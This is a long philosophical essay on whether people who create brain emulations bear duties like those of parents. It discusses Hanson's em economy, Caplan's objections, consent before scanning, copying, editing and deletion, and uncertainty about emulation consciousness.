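Couples can conceive by accident, and a woman's right over her own body limits what anyone else may do about her pregnancy. Neither point applies to someone who creates a brain emulation, because there is no pregnancy and the program does nothing until somebody runs it. If reliable contraception has left parents with fewer excuses for creating lives likely to be bad, the makers of emulations seem to have even fewer.

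### Hanson's scenario

Robin Hanson described a world of emulations in the essay *If Uploads Come First* (Extropy magazine, 1994) and the book *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposed that designing a human-level mind from scratch would be so hard that people would learn to copy brains first. A team could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, by identifying its small parts and their connections, modelling how each part responds to its neighbours, and running the whole model on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program.

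AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so Hanson was probably wrong about which would come first. That undermines his economic forecast, since he expected cheap human-level AI to end the era of emulations, but it doesn't settle what anyone who could create an emulation ought to do.

In Hanson's scenario, most of the consequences come from copying emulations. Parents take about two decades to raise a child, who then needs training, but a copy of an emulated lawyer can start legal work at once. The number of emulations could therefore grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, if someone paid for it.

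Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is indifferent to having more people like herself around. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to start without her job, her spouse or her possessions. She might well agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living on what it could earn. The copy could also start in debt, paying off a loan for its own brain and body.

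Suppose a copy costs $10 a day to run, repays $5 a day on its loan, and finds life worth living if it has $2 a day left over. If lawyers earn $200 a day, it is worth making more copies until competition brings the wage down to $17. Most lawyers would refuse to work for that, but a few willing ones are enough to push wages that low, because they can keep copying themselves. Hanson thought a large share of all contract lawyers might end up as copies of one person.

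Hanson expected much the same in other trades, though more slowly where emulations had to learn the job or lacked a suitable body. Total wealth would rise while wealth per emulation fell, and an emulation that ran out of money would face eviction from its brain and body. In *The Age of Em*, he assumes wages near subsistence and an economy that doubles every month. Ordinary humans in this scenario can no longer earn a living by working, but most live comfortably on their investments.

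### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) found complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece was a cubic millimetre of cortex, and in a human sample of about the same size, researchers had fully checked only 104 of some 16,000 cells. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The model had over 125,000 neurons and drove a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but the company conceded in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that it was "still very much a work-in-progress". Two weeks later, The Transmitter reported that a team led by Bing Wen Brunton had trained a model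 based on a worm's wiring to move a virtual fly body, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that anyone has reproduced a fly's brain. In September 2026 researchers released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and hobbyists soon connected it to video games. Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map records how many connections run from one neuron to another but not their exact strength or delay, so modellers have to guess or fit those values.

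### Who compares makers with parents

Hanson wrote in 1994 that an emulation thinking of copying itself is "much like a parent considering making a child", because it would consider what the copy would cost, how well the copy could live, and how much it wanted another person like itself. He was predicting how many copies people would make, not saying how many they should make. He mentioned contraception only as one influence on how many babies people have.

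Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that some possible AIs would not differ from human beings in any morally relevant way, and that we would owe such beings more than we ordinarily owe human strangers because we would have created them. Our obligations would resemble those of "parent to child or god to creature". This is mainly a parental duty, so a maker could fulfil it perfectly and still have been wrong to create the AI.

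The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski (2022) writes in *Sims and Vulnerability* that makers of emulations "are like parents" because they too would bring new sentient persons into the world. He considers requiring makers to hold a licence, as LaFollette proposed for parents. But he doubts that licensing would protect emulations well, since people with money or prestige at stake would try to influence whoever issued the licences.

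Anders Sandberg, whom Chomanski credits with pioneering the ethics of emulation, has written more about how people should treat emulations than about parenthood. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) proposes, roughly, that people treat an emulated animal as if it could feel whatever the original could. Sandberg points out that anyone with access to the computer could erase, alter or secretly copy a human emulation. He therefore suggests strict privacy protection, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware that runs an emulation, since that hardware is in a sense its body.

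Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he once switched off his office computer and wondered whether he had killed the neural network he was simulating. He decided that it was simpler than the bacteria he stepped on, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about. He also told Gizmodo that emulations might have rights but still have "existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to express what they wanted. The makers of such an emulation would be in much the same position as parents who knowingly had a child with a life not worth living.

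### Adding contraception to the comparison

What contraception did to parents' excuses can make the comparison stricter. The following argument is a reconstruction and does not come from Hanson, Sandberg or Chomanski:

1. Parents without reliable contraception often have a good excuse for a child born into hardship, because they could have avoided the birth only by giving up sex.
2. Parents with reliable contraception have less excuse, because they could have avoided the birth at small cost.
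3. An emulation exists only because someone chose to run it, and anyone can avoid creating one by doing nothing.
4. People are more responsible for creating someone the more easily they could have avoided it, whether that person has a brain or runs on a computer.
5. Therefore the maker of an emulation is at least as responsible for its existence as a parent with perfect contraception is for a child's.

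This conclusion is only about responsibility. A duty also requires the premise that there is moral reason not to create an emulation whose life is likely to be bad. Given that premise, makers have a duty not to create such emulations unless refraining would mean giving up more than anyone may fairly demand.

Premise 3 is true of running a program, but people can run a program deliberately without knowing they are creating someone. Chomanski reports that Thomas Metzinger, John Basl and Sander Beckers worry that researchers who build conscious machines may cause enormous suffering by mistake, because nobody can reliably tell when a system becomes conscious. A team that emulates a mouse, or part of a human brain, might be in this position. They would be more like a couple relying on withdrawal, who don't intend to create anyone but know they might, than a couple with perfect contraception. A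 team running a complete human emulation would have much less excuse, because the emulation could tell them how it felt.

Theft could also bring an emulation into existence without its original maker's choice. In the Extropy essay, Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of someone, millions of copies might end up "tortured into working as slaves". The pirates would be responsible for running them, but a company that left the file poorly protected would share the blame. Weinberg compares eggs and sperm to a pet lion, but the comparison arguably suits a stored brain scan better.

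Some philosophers doubt that emulations would be conscious, and if they weren't, their makers would have no one to be responsible for. Chomanski cites Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular electrical and chemical hardware, in which case an emulation might behave like a person and feel nothing. Hanson set the question aside in 1994, observing that an emulation would have to act as if it felt things, so many people would believe that it did. Doubt about consciousness reduces the expected badness of creating an emulation that would be miserable if conscious, but only near-certainty that it would not be conscious reduces that badness to almost nothing.

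The larger problem is that makers lose something by refraining. They are always in the position of a couple who want a child, because nobody pays to run an emulation without wanting something from it. A firm that refrains gives up profit, and a lawyer who refrains may give up company. Makers with complete control over whether an emulation exists therefore cannot say that they could not help creating it, but they still have to give up something they want if they refrain. Whether lost profit should count for anything like as much as childlessness depends partly on how much makers' motives matter.

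### Hanson's defence

Hanson could accept all four premises and the conclusion about responsibility, and still see nothing wrong with creating poor emulations, because he disputes that their lives would be bad. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, Hanson reassures readers who find near-subsistence wages frightening. He calls living near subsistence "by far the usual case" and writes that nearly all animals have lived this way, as did nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago and as a billion people still do.

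The fact that our ancestors had children in poverty cannot by itself justify creating poor emulations. A labourer in 1800 whose children grew up poor could say that he would have had to give up sex to avoid having them. Even if that excused him, it would not excuse a company that starts a thousand equally poor emulations because it wants the work done. To use our ancestors as a precedent, Hanson has to hold that they needed no excuse, because their children's lives were worth living.

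Hanson does hold this view. In an online exchange with Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford, he said Armstrong seemed to think the typical human in history had a life not worth living. Armstrong answered that he would have preferred those lives to be better rather than more numerous. Asked to compare his scenario with life now, Hanson said it would add trillions of emulations with worthwhile lives to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, which sounded good to him.

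Armstrong could agree that all those lives were worth living and still object to creating them. The two men disagree about whether more worthwhile lives can make up for a lower quality of life. Hanson thinks they can, as total utilitarians do. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry gives no weight to the happiness that emulations would miss by never existing, so the prospect of trillions of worthwhile lives gives that person no reason to create any of them.

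Caplan asked Hanson to put numbers on his values and published the answers on Econlib (2016). On a scale from 0 (the worst future) to 10 (the best), Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans carry on without any AI until they naturally die out. He gave 5 to one that reaches the stage of emulations, and 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later. He insisted that his book was about facts and that his values had no bearing on its quality. He gave the 5 partly because he believed a civilisation with emulations would have a better chance of lasting, so the ratings are not an exact measure of how much he values the emulations' own lives. Caplan replied that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that even infinitely many emulations would not make up for it.

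Hanson's best point is that poverty need not hurt emulations in the ways it hurts us. He writes that they need not go hungry, fall ill, become exhausted or feel pain. Most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, entertainment could be excellent, and emulations that could no longer compete could retire comfortably. They also would not suffer from low status as poor people do now, because most of those around them would be equally poor.

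A subsistence wage usually means a miserable life for a human being, but it need not for an emulation. A human being on such a wage has barely enough food, and one bad harvest or illness can be fatal. An emulation on a subsistence wage can pay for its electricity and hardware, and might feel as healthy as the person it was copied from did on the day of the scan. Someone who thinks it wrong to have a child in extreme poverty because the child would go hungry does not have the same objection to creating a poor emulation.

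But some of these comforts cost money. An emulation whose pay just covers its running costs cannot save for retirement, so somebody else would have to pay for it, and competing employers in Hanson's scenario would have little reason to. His point about status is also questionable, since poor emulations would share the world with humans living on investments. In 1994 he thought some emulations might seem like "gods" to others.

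The first emulations would face worse risks than poverty. Hanson himself expected that an emulation with no connection to the world would go mad or attempt suicide, and that so would most early versions with some important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. By his account, then, researchers would probably create lives not worth living before they created good ones.

### Caplan's replies

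Caplan thought that Hanson's appeal to history would make readers more frightened. He imagined middle-class American parents who learn that their child is destined to earn a subsistence wage. He thought they would feel even worse if they were told that nearly every animal and most of our ancestors had the same fate.

Caplan is surely right about the parents, but besides asking whether the child's life will be worth living, they are comparing its prospects with the comfortable upbringing they expected. An emulation might have had no chance of a richer life, because its maker would otherwise not have run it at all. His example is therefore better evidence that a subsistence life is bad by present standards than that nobody may create one. It has more force where makers can choose between many poor emulations and a smaller number who are better off. Parents with that choice would usually have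 fewer children, and few people would call them selfish.

Caplan also replied that even if an emulation need not feel hunger, exhaustion or pain, its creators could still inflict them, and he asked why they would not use the threat to make it work harder. Hanson had already argued that employers in advanced industries today hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it does little to motivate skilled workers. Caplan answered that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Under Stalin and Hitler, forced labourers could not quit, and their masters used pain freely. Even Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb, and Caplan considered that fear a powerful motivator.

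The examples show that skilled work does not protect people from threats if they cannot leave. How far the examples apply to emulations depends on whether emulations would be free. In 1994 Hanson advised against treating them as property or slaves, and thought the best way to keep the peace was to integrate them fully into society. But he noted that someone could torture an emulation without leaving physical evidence. Elsewhere in the review, Caplan predicts that makers would mostly copy humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. This weakens his own point, because such people would seldom need threatening.

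Caplan offers the argument about pain as a criticism of Hanson "on his own terms". He accuses Hanson of quietly assuming that emulations are as human as we are, so Caplan's argument doesn't require him to believe that they could suffer. He also doesn't argue that makers would have a duty not to create them. His replies matter to the procreative argument because they imply that the emulations' prospects are worse than Hanson allows.

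A small risk of torture can make a life's expected value negative when the rest of the life is only modestly good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor emulation's life is worth 10 if its employer treats it decently and minus 500 if its employer tortures it. Its expected value falls below zero once the chance of torture passes about 2 per cent. If the decent life were worth 100, that threshold would be about 17 per cent. So the closer emulations live to subsistence, the more certain a maker must be that nobody will torture them.

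Chomanski imagines a genie who offers Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo turned into a child with a high chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's moods, personality and intelligence, or kill the child, at any time in its life. Chomanski thinks whether Balthasar may accept depends on how other people behave. He may accept if everyone can be relied on to act justly, but must refuse if people enjoy cruelty. In the real world the answer is unclear, and depends on how well institutions restrain people with such power.

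Chomanski suggests that emulations could spend some of their income on protection from agencies competing for their business. An emulation that could change agencies would not depend on anyone's kindness. The proposal might work for a well-paid emulation, but the emulations Hanson describes would earn little more than it cost to run them. Those most in need of protection would be least able to pay for it, so somebody else would have to provide it.

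### Objecting only to carelessness

One commenter on a blog post about Hanson's scenario objected only to creating emulations carelessly, knowing that they would not have good lives. The commenter would have had no complaint if the law made creators responsible for ensuring that their emulations could support themselves, or if emulations had a welfare programme. Society already expects parents to look after their children well or hand them over to somebody who will, and the commenter saw no reason to exempt the makers of emulations.

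Under the commenter's rule, makers have a procreative duty not to start an emulation whose prospects are poor, and a parental duty to support any emulation they do start. The second duty makes the first easier to meet, because a guaranteed income improves the emulation's prospects. In the example of the lawyers, anyone who had to guarantee each copy $50 a day would stop making copies when the wage fell to about that level, long before it reached $17. The rule would therefore lead to fewer emulations, but each would be better off.

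Someone replied that an emulation could always choose a painless death. If every emulation had that option, few would spend long in a life they found unbearable, which is more than parents can promise a sick infant. But an owner who profits from an emulation's work has a reason to take the option away. Even a secure option protects an emulation only from the very worst lives, since one that would rather not die may still have a life well below what its maker ought to provide.

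### How the verdict changes with the standard

Hanson, Armstrong and the commenter can agree that makers are responsible for the emulations they create. They disagree about the added premise that there is moral reason not to create these particular lives. Hanson denies it for poor but worthwhile lives, while Armstrong and the commenter want emulations to have better lives than that. The table applies the four standards for a child's life to an emulation of the kind Hanson describes and to one whose employer uses pain as Caplan suggests. It assumes that emulations are conscious and that the maker knows what their lives will be like.

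| Standard | Poor but free of pain | Driven to work by pain |
|---|---|---|
| Life worth living | Permitted | Wrong if the pain outweighs the good in its life |
| Mill's ordinary chances | Permitted if most emulations live like this | Permitted if most emulations live like this |
| Decent minimum | Depends on what the minimum includes | Wrong |
| Best expected life | Wrong if the maker could create a better-off emulation instead | Wrong if the maker could create a better-off emulation instead |

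Mill's standard gives an absurd answer for emulations. If employers tormented nearly every emulation, a new one would still have the ordinary chances for its kind, so by that standard its maker would do no wrong. Comparing emulations with human beings would avoid this result, but then even Hanson's contented workers might fail to meet the standard, because they would be far poorer than the humans living on investments.

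Purdy's list of what a decent minimum includes would have to change for emulations. They can do without the clean water and nutritious food on it, but they would need other things, such as secure hardware, protection from tampering and enough computing time to think at a normal speed. A subsistence wage might cover the computing time, but it is less likely to cover leisure, since a resting emulation still costs money to run and earns nothing. Someone who thinks a decent life must include free time could therefore condemn Hanson's scenario even if no emulation ever felt pain.

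Weinberg's test is more favourable to Hanson. Under it, one accepts the risks of one's own birth in exchange for permission to have children, and an emulation could use that permission almost at once by copying itself. Some people would probably accept a life of painless, poorly paid work on those terms, so creating such a life would not be wrong by her test. But hardly anyone would accept a high risk of torture for the freedom to impose the same risk on a copy.

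## Where parents and makers of emulations differ

Weinberg has to imagine what risks a child could rationally accept, because nobody can consult the child before it exists. The maker of an emulation can first consult the person whose brain will be scanned, who is very like the emulation. Makers would also have far more power than parents over the life that follows, and would usually have different motives for starting it.

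### Consent before the scan

Shiffrin objected that parents impose the harms of life on a child who cannot consent. A human emulation, however, might wake up remembering that it consented. Suppose Ruth signs a contract that lets a firm scan her brain and run one copy as a clerk. The copy remembers reading the terms, thinking them over and signing as clearly as Ruth does.

Whether the copy agreed depends partly on whether the copy is Ruth. Michael Cerullo argued in 2015 that personal identity can branch into several copies, each with a consciousness continuous with the original's, according to Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*. In that case, Ruth agreed on behalf of someone she would become. Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, explains that this holds only if identity requires nothing more than the same mental information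 at the moment of branching. If identity also requires continuity in space, the copy is somebody else. Parfit considered a person who divides into two and concluded that "I shall be neither resulting person" (quoted in Kent's 2019 *Replication Ethics*), but he still thought division about as good as ordinary survival.

Suppose that Ruth takes the fee and retires while the copy processes insurance claims for decades. If the copy is a different person, Ruth's signature binds it no more than a mother's signature binds her daughter. If the copy is Ruth, it may still change its mind. People resign from jobs they remember accepting, and no decent legal system would enforce a contract to work for life with no right to leave. On either view, a maker cannot use the contract to justify preventing the copy from leaving.

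Ruth's consent is still some evidence about the copy's prospects, because she knows her own tastes better than any parent knows a future child's. The evidence is weak if she bears none of the burden, but better if she expects to bear it herself, as she might if scanning kills her and leaves no original to enjoy the island. Live Science reports that scanning will most likely destroy the original brain, which makes it resemble assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

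The number of copies matters too. Suppose life on the island is worth 100, a clerk's life is worth minus 20, and Ruth thinks she is equally likely to end up living any of the resulting lives. With one copy, the average is 40 and she may well sign, but with a thousand copies it falls to about minus 20 and she should refuse. Even if she signs for only one copy, though, that copy's life is not worth living.

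Some artificial minds would have no single original to ask for consent. In IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, Martine Rothblatt accepts that a mind created in research could not consent to being "born", and suggests that a guardian, such as a review board or an attorney, could consent for it. Alternatively, people could donate records of their own minds after researchers had fully explained the risks. A donor's consent covers only what the donor knew about. It can weaken the maker's duty when the copy is unaltered, lives on the terms the original accepted, and is free to leave. Otherwise the maker has no more permission than a parent.

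### Choosing, editing and storing a mind

Parents influence a child's surroundings and character but don't fully control either. In 1800, for example, a child might go hungry because of a bad harvest the parents couldn't prevent. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that makers might be able to set an artificial mind's ordinary level of happiness. Someone running a simulated world could also decide whether harvests fail, bring other disasters on the minds living there, resurrect the dead, or change the past by returning to a saved state. That person would be directly responsible for much of those minds' joy and suffering.

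Control over timing strengthens the duty in another way, because it can remove the non-identity problem. If Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl had waited, she would have had a different child, but a brain scan can be stored unchanged and run later. Suppose a firm starts Ruth's copy this year, alone and on unreliable hardware, when it could have run the same file in three years with companions and legal protection. The copy would have woken with the same memories and character either way, so it can complain that it would have been better off if the firm had waited. Even someone who agrees with Boonin that the girl does nothing wrong should take this complaint seriously.

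A copy run in poor conditions can't complain that it would otherwise have had a better life if the firm would never have run the file. If the firm runs a thousand copies in poor conditions instead of one in comfort, most of them can't make that complaint either. But a maker who can wait has the same simple reason to do so as a parent who can give a child a better start later, and a maker who doesn't wait also makes the copy a victim.

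Editing raises a different problem. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that any AI with the moral standing of a human being should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values its makers did not give it. They are especially worried that makers will be tempted to give such an AI a desire to "cheerfully sacrifice itself for its creators' benefit".

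A firm could edit Ruth's copy so that it loves insurance claims and never thinks of leaving. The copy would rate its life highly, but because the firm chose that answer, it would be weaker evidence of a good life than a high rating from someone who has got used to hunger. Parents who bring up a son to take over the farm also shape what he wants, but he can still decide to move to the city. Someone who thinks only pleasant experience matters may see nothing wrong with the edit if it works. By any standard that counts freedom or self-respect as part of a good life, the edit makes the copy's life worse and leaves it unable to notice. The edit also goes beyond what Ruth agreed to, which was a copy of herself.

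Pausing an emulation is less serious, because the emulation would notice nothing while it was off, but it might wake to find that its friends had aged ten years. Gizmodo mentions the question of whether emulations would have a right to run in real time, so they could take part in the rest of society.

Ending an emulation is much more serious. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". He also argues, in a passage quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, that if we may not pull the plug on a human in some condition, we may not do so to an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories could have large numbers of emulated patients who need costly computing and have no realistic chance of a cure. Makers therefore cannot treat deletion as an easy way to correct their mistakes, and should consider the cost of lifelong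 care before they begin.

### Whether a painless exit excuses the risk

An emulation might have the power to end its own life painlessly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 90 per cent chance of a life worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of one worth minus 200. The expected value of its life is 9 minus 20, or minus 11. If the emulation could end a bad life soon enough to limit its value to minus 5, the expected value would rise to 8.5. Parents cannot offer a comparable option to an infant with Tay-Sachs disease, because the infant cannot understand such a choice.

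The calculation assumes that an emulation in misery would end its life in time. A badly modelled early version might be too confused to decide. A good copy of a human mind would have a human fear of death, and many people endure terrible suffering because they want to live or because others depend on them. Their choice to go on living does not make their suffering acceptable or excuse whoever caused it.

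If a couple conceived despite a one-in-ten risk of an agonising disease, planning to offer the child a painless death at eighteen, hardly anyone would think the offer made their decision permissible. The child would first have to suffer enough to prefer death, and would then lose everything else he or she hoped for. An emulation with a secure way to end its life might suffer for minutes rather than eighteen years, so having that option could justify a small risk of misery that would otherwise be too large. It could not justify a high risk, and it would not justify creating an emulation with a poor but bearable life that it would never choose to end.

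Unlike a child, an emulation could be given the ability to pause itself until conditions improved, which would protect it better than the ability to die. But someone would have to restart it, and a maker who no longer needed its work might not.

### Creating someone for use

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind that creates an emulation, Emma, and then aligns her, which means testing and altering her until her goals suit human beings. They argue that creating her plausibly wrongs her, because of six features that many cases of human procreation lack:

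1. OpenMind creates Emma for use, without planning to love her or promote her happiness for her own sake.
2. It can foresee the harms that it will inflict on her, and can see that they will not be mainly for her benefit.
3. She undergoes many millennia of mental processing during alignment, so the harms are far greater than those in a typical human life.
4. OpenMind may have to create and destroy many unaligned versions of her to get one aligned version.
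5. A company has no well-being, so creating her is not an important good for OpenMind as raising a child is for many people.
6. OpenMind cannot appeal to a liberal freedom to procreate, because creating Emma endangers humanity and guarding against the danger would partly mean restricting her own freedom to procreate.

Bradley and Saad add that people can accept all this without thinking that humans should stop having children. That is true of typical parents, but less obvious for the many parents who have had children to work on the farm or to support them in old age.

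Parents, too, sometimes have children for their labour, as when a farmer wants help with the harvest. He may also love the child, or come to. Most people would judge him less by why he wanted a child than by whether he puts the child's interests first when they conflict with the farm's. A company could in principle put an emulation's interests first too, so wanting its labour is not enough to show that the company wrongs the emulation by creating it.

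Like OpenMind, parents who plan to send a child of eight to herd goats or work in a mill can foresee the hardship. Their usual defence is that the work helps to feed the whole family, including the child. This is a good defence of sending an existing child to work, but a much weaker one of conceiving a child for that purpose, since the child would not need feeding if the parents had not conceived it. Emma would not need feeding either if OpenMind had not created her, so the company has no such defence. Parents who could have managed without the child's labour are in much the same position as OpenMind.

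No parent could inflict millennia of suffering, and the scale of that harm counts heavily against OpenMind. But the harm depends on how the company makes Emma, so this objection would not apply to a maker who found a quick and painless method.

Destroying unwanted versions of an emulation has no close parallel among parents either. A family in 1700 that needed two grown sons had to expect other children to die, but it did not kill the ones who proved unsuitable. Couples who discard embryos after genetic tests come closer, though few people believe that an early embryo can think or feel.

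Companies would probably make most emulations. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists about computer systems capable of experience. Participants widely expected companies to lead production in the first decade, although the question assumed that the first such system would come from machine learning rather than brain emulation. A company has no well-being of its own, but its staff, owners and customers lose something if it makes no emulations. Their losses are mostly small, and they have other ways to earn and spend money. An old couple without a pension or a son may go hungry, so parents who have children for support can sometimes appeal to a need that hardly any company shares.

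Bradley and Saad's point about the freedom to procreate depends on Emma's being dangerous, so it would not apply to a harmless emulation. DeGrazia and Millum's appeal to control over one's own body gives a more general reason to treat parents and makers differently. It protects a woman who wants a child to work on the farm as fully as one who wants a child to love. A firm that starts a program has no such protection, because it is not using its own body. Governments may therefore stop a maker in some cases where they may not stop a parent, even if the two do equal wrong.

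### Gratitude for a life worth living

A company accused of exploiting its emulations might reply that the emulations owe it their existence and should be grateful for any life worth living. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt. They imagine a robot with a humanlike mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be thankful for the time it has had.

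People sometimes defend eating humanely raised meat in a similar way. A steer lives happily until the rancher kills it. The rancher would not have bred it otherwise, so its life and death together seem good on the whole. Schwitzgebel and Garza are not sure how well this argument works for farm animals, but they reject it for AIs with humanlike minds. They think the robot's owner is more like Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep supporting him, so they kill him painlessly. They would not have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza say the boy may in some sense owe his parents his existence, but this does not entitle them to kill him.

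The example is decisive against killing the boy, and therefore against switching off a humanlike emulation to save money. It is less clear what the example implies about creating him. Suppose Ana and Vijay had known that an incurable disease would kill any child of theirs at nine, after eight happy years. Such a child's life would be worth living, and the non-identity problem would arise again. Hanson could agree with everything Schwitzgebel and Garza say about the boat and still think it permissible to create poor emulations, as long as nobody shuts them down for convenience.

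Their answer does make creation a bigger commitment. At $10 a month, the total cost of maintaining the robot exceeds the cost of building it in less than nine years. Parents can usually stop supporting a child after about two decades, but an emulation that does not age might need support for centuries if its skills become worthless. By Velleman's reasoning about the child in the swimming pool, people who cannot meet that commitment should not take it on.

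Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that makers have special obligations to their creations because they are responsible for the creations' existence and many of their features. They think employment is usually too weak a model, though it might suit an AI that can support itself and takes the job willingly. Parenthood fits better when the AI cannot survive without its maker, but an AI with mature judgement from the start is unlike a child. A human emulation would need no upbringing, yet could depend on its maker as completely as a newborn does. In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) extend the argument to other kinds of artificial life, whose creators may have obligations like those of a parent or a pet owner.

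MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) objects that parents look after their children because of a deep hormonal impulse rather than a principle. People feel a similar impulse towards things that look like them, so robots are more likely to gain the standing of children if they have expressive faces and only four limbs. This may well be right about what would move people to treat robots kindly. But a father who feels nothing for his baby still has to feed it, so the objection does not show what people owe robots.

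Millum's view that parental duties depend on convention causes more difficulty, because no society has a settled convention about starting emulations, and makers might owe very little until one develops. But Millum's comparison of parents to a doctor who had no safer drug does not excuse makers. A maker who could have given an emulation secure hardware or a calmer temperament, and did not, is like a doctor who had a safer drug and did not use it.

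### Makers and institutions

How well an emulation lives will also depend on people its maker never meets. Chomanski adapts a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is extremely vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can supply it, and he is free to withhold it. She becomes less vulnerable if others can supply it, if she needs it less, or if rules limit his freedom to refuse. Small children are extremely vulnerable but grow out of it, whereas emulations might have adult minds and remain extremely vulnerable all their lives. Emulations would not choose their dependence, unlike airline passengers, who also rely on others for their survival.

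Chomanski assumes that most people are neither exceptionally virtuous nor sadistic, so he thinks protection depends less on the virtue of individual makers than on institutions that give them an incentive to treat emulations well. He doubts that officials would reliably protect emulations. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's well-being, and expects emulations to fare worse than children because their makers would lack a parent's bond with them. He found little solid evidence that research ethics committees protect human subjects, and doubts that voters would bother to check how emulations were treated.

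Besides competing protection agencies, he suggests letting emulations change citizenship at will, so that countries would compete for their taxes. If the scanned person survives as the emulation, he or she could also sign up with an agency before the scan. Emulated cats and dogs could do none of this. He proposes letting anyone sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, though he admits this would give people a financial interest in abuse.

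Much of Chomanski's scepticism applies to his own proposals, because imperfect people would run the agencies too. He concedes that countries might attract research by narrowing what counts as abuse. An emulation also cannot change its agency or country unless someone already guarantees that it can leave its employer's computer.

Even if Chomanski is right that institutions matter more than makers' characters, individual makers must still decide whether to create emulations where institutions are poor. Parents in a country at war face a similar decision, but peace may come too late for them to have children. A maker can leave the scan in storage until emulations have proper protection, so the duty to wait is stricter for makers than for parents.

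### Doubt about consciousness

Makers of emulations, unlike parents, have to wonder whether what they create will be conscious. Schwitzgebel and Garza warn that people who wrongly deny that artificial minds are conscious may enslave and kill without realising it, while people who wrongly believe they are conscious may sacrifice real human interests for machines that have none. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore recommend an "Excluded Middle Policy" of creating only AIs whose moral status is clear one way or the other.

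Human emulations would fall in the disputed middle, at least at first. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median probability of 90 per cent that a computer system could have experiences in principle, and considered brain simulations the most likely kind to have them. They disagreed about whether such systems' lives would be good or bad on balance, but leaned slightly towards good. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think the subject especially important.

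Sandberg told Live Science that we should treat emulated people well even if we doubt that they feel anything. This is sensible once an emulation exists, because treating an unconscious program well usually wastes only money. Before then, a maker can avoid the question by not creating the emulation.

Doubt about consciousness can weaken the duty, but slight doubt may not remove it. Suppose an emulation's life would be worth minus 20 if it were conscious, and its maker would gain 15. If the emulation is certain to be conscious, the harm outweighs the gain. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected harm falls to 10, which is less than the gain, but at 90 per cent it is 18, which is more. Many people would refuse to trade an emulation's misery for its maker's profit, as they would refuse to trade a child's misery for its parents' gain. Even those who accept the trade have to apply the same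 discount to the good lives in Hanson's scenario, since his trillions of contented workers might feel nothing.

### Whether identical copies count separately

Even if emulations are conscious, it is unclear how to count them. Kent imagines that Alice, aged 21, is dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Researchers can scan it and let her live out her life in a rich simulated world, cut off from ours. They could run the same life N times, or run one life for each of N different dying people. Kent assumes that every emulation is conscious and that no copy of Alice knows about the others. If each life has value V, both options are worth N × V. Repeating Alice's life would be cheaper, because it takes only one scan.

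Kent distinguishes two views on which running Alice's life N times is worse than giving N different people one life each. Replication futility is the view that repeating her life adds no value. One argument for it is that, if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, all the identical runs might amount to a single set of experiences. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that repeating her life adds less value than giving a life to someone new. It also seems unfair to give Alice N lives and everybody else none. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people.

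Hanson's copied lawyers would become different because they would work on different cases. But Kent argues that tiny differences cannot matter much. If an exact repeat of Alice's life adds nothing, a repeat in which one spot in her vision is briefly a different shade can add very little. It is uncertain how far this extends to lawyers with the same memories and similar working days. As a made-up example, a thousand lawyers whose lives are each worth 10 would total 10,000 if they all count separately, but little more than 10 if they are similar enough for replication futility to apply. In that case, one comfortable lawyer with a life worth 50 would be better than all thousand. Hanson's case for creating great numbers of poor emulations therefore depends partly on how different the copies would be.

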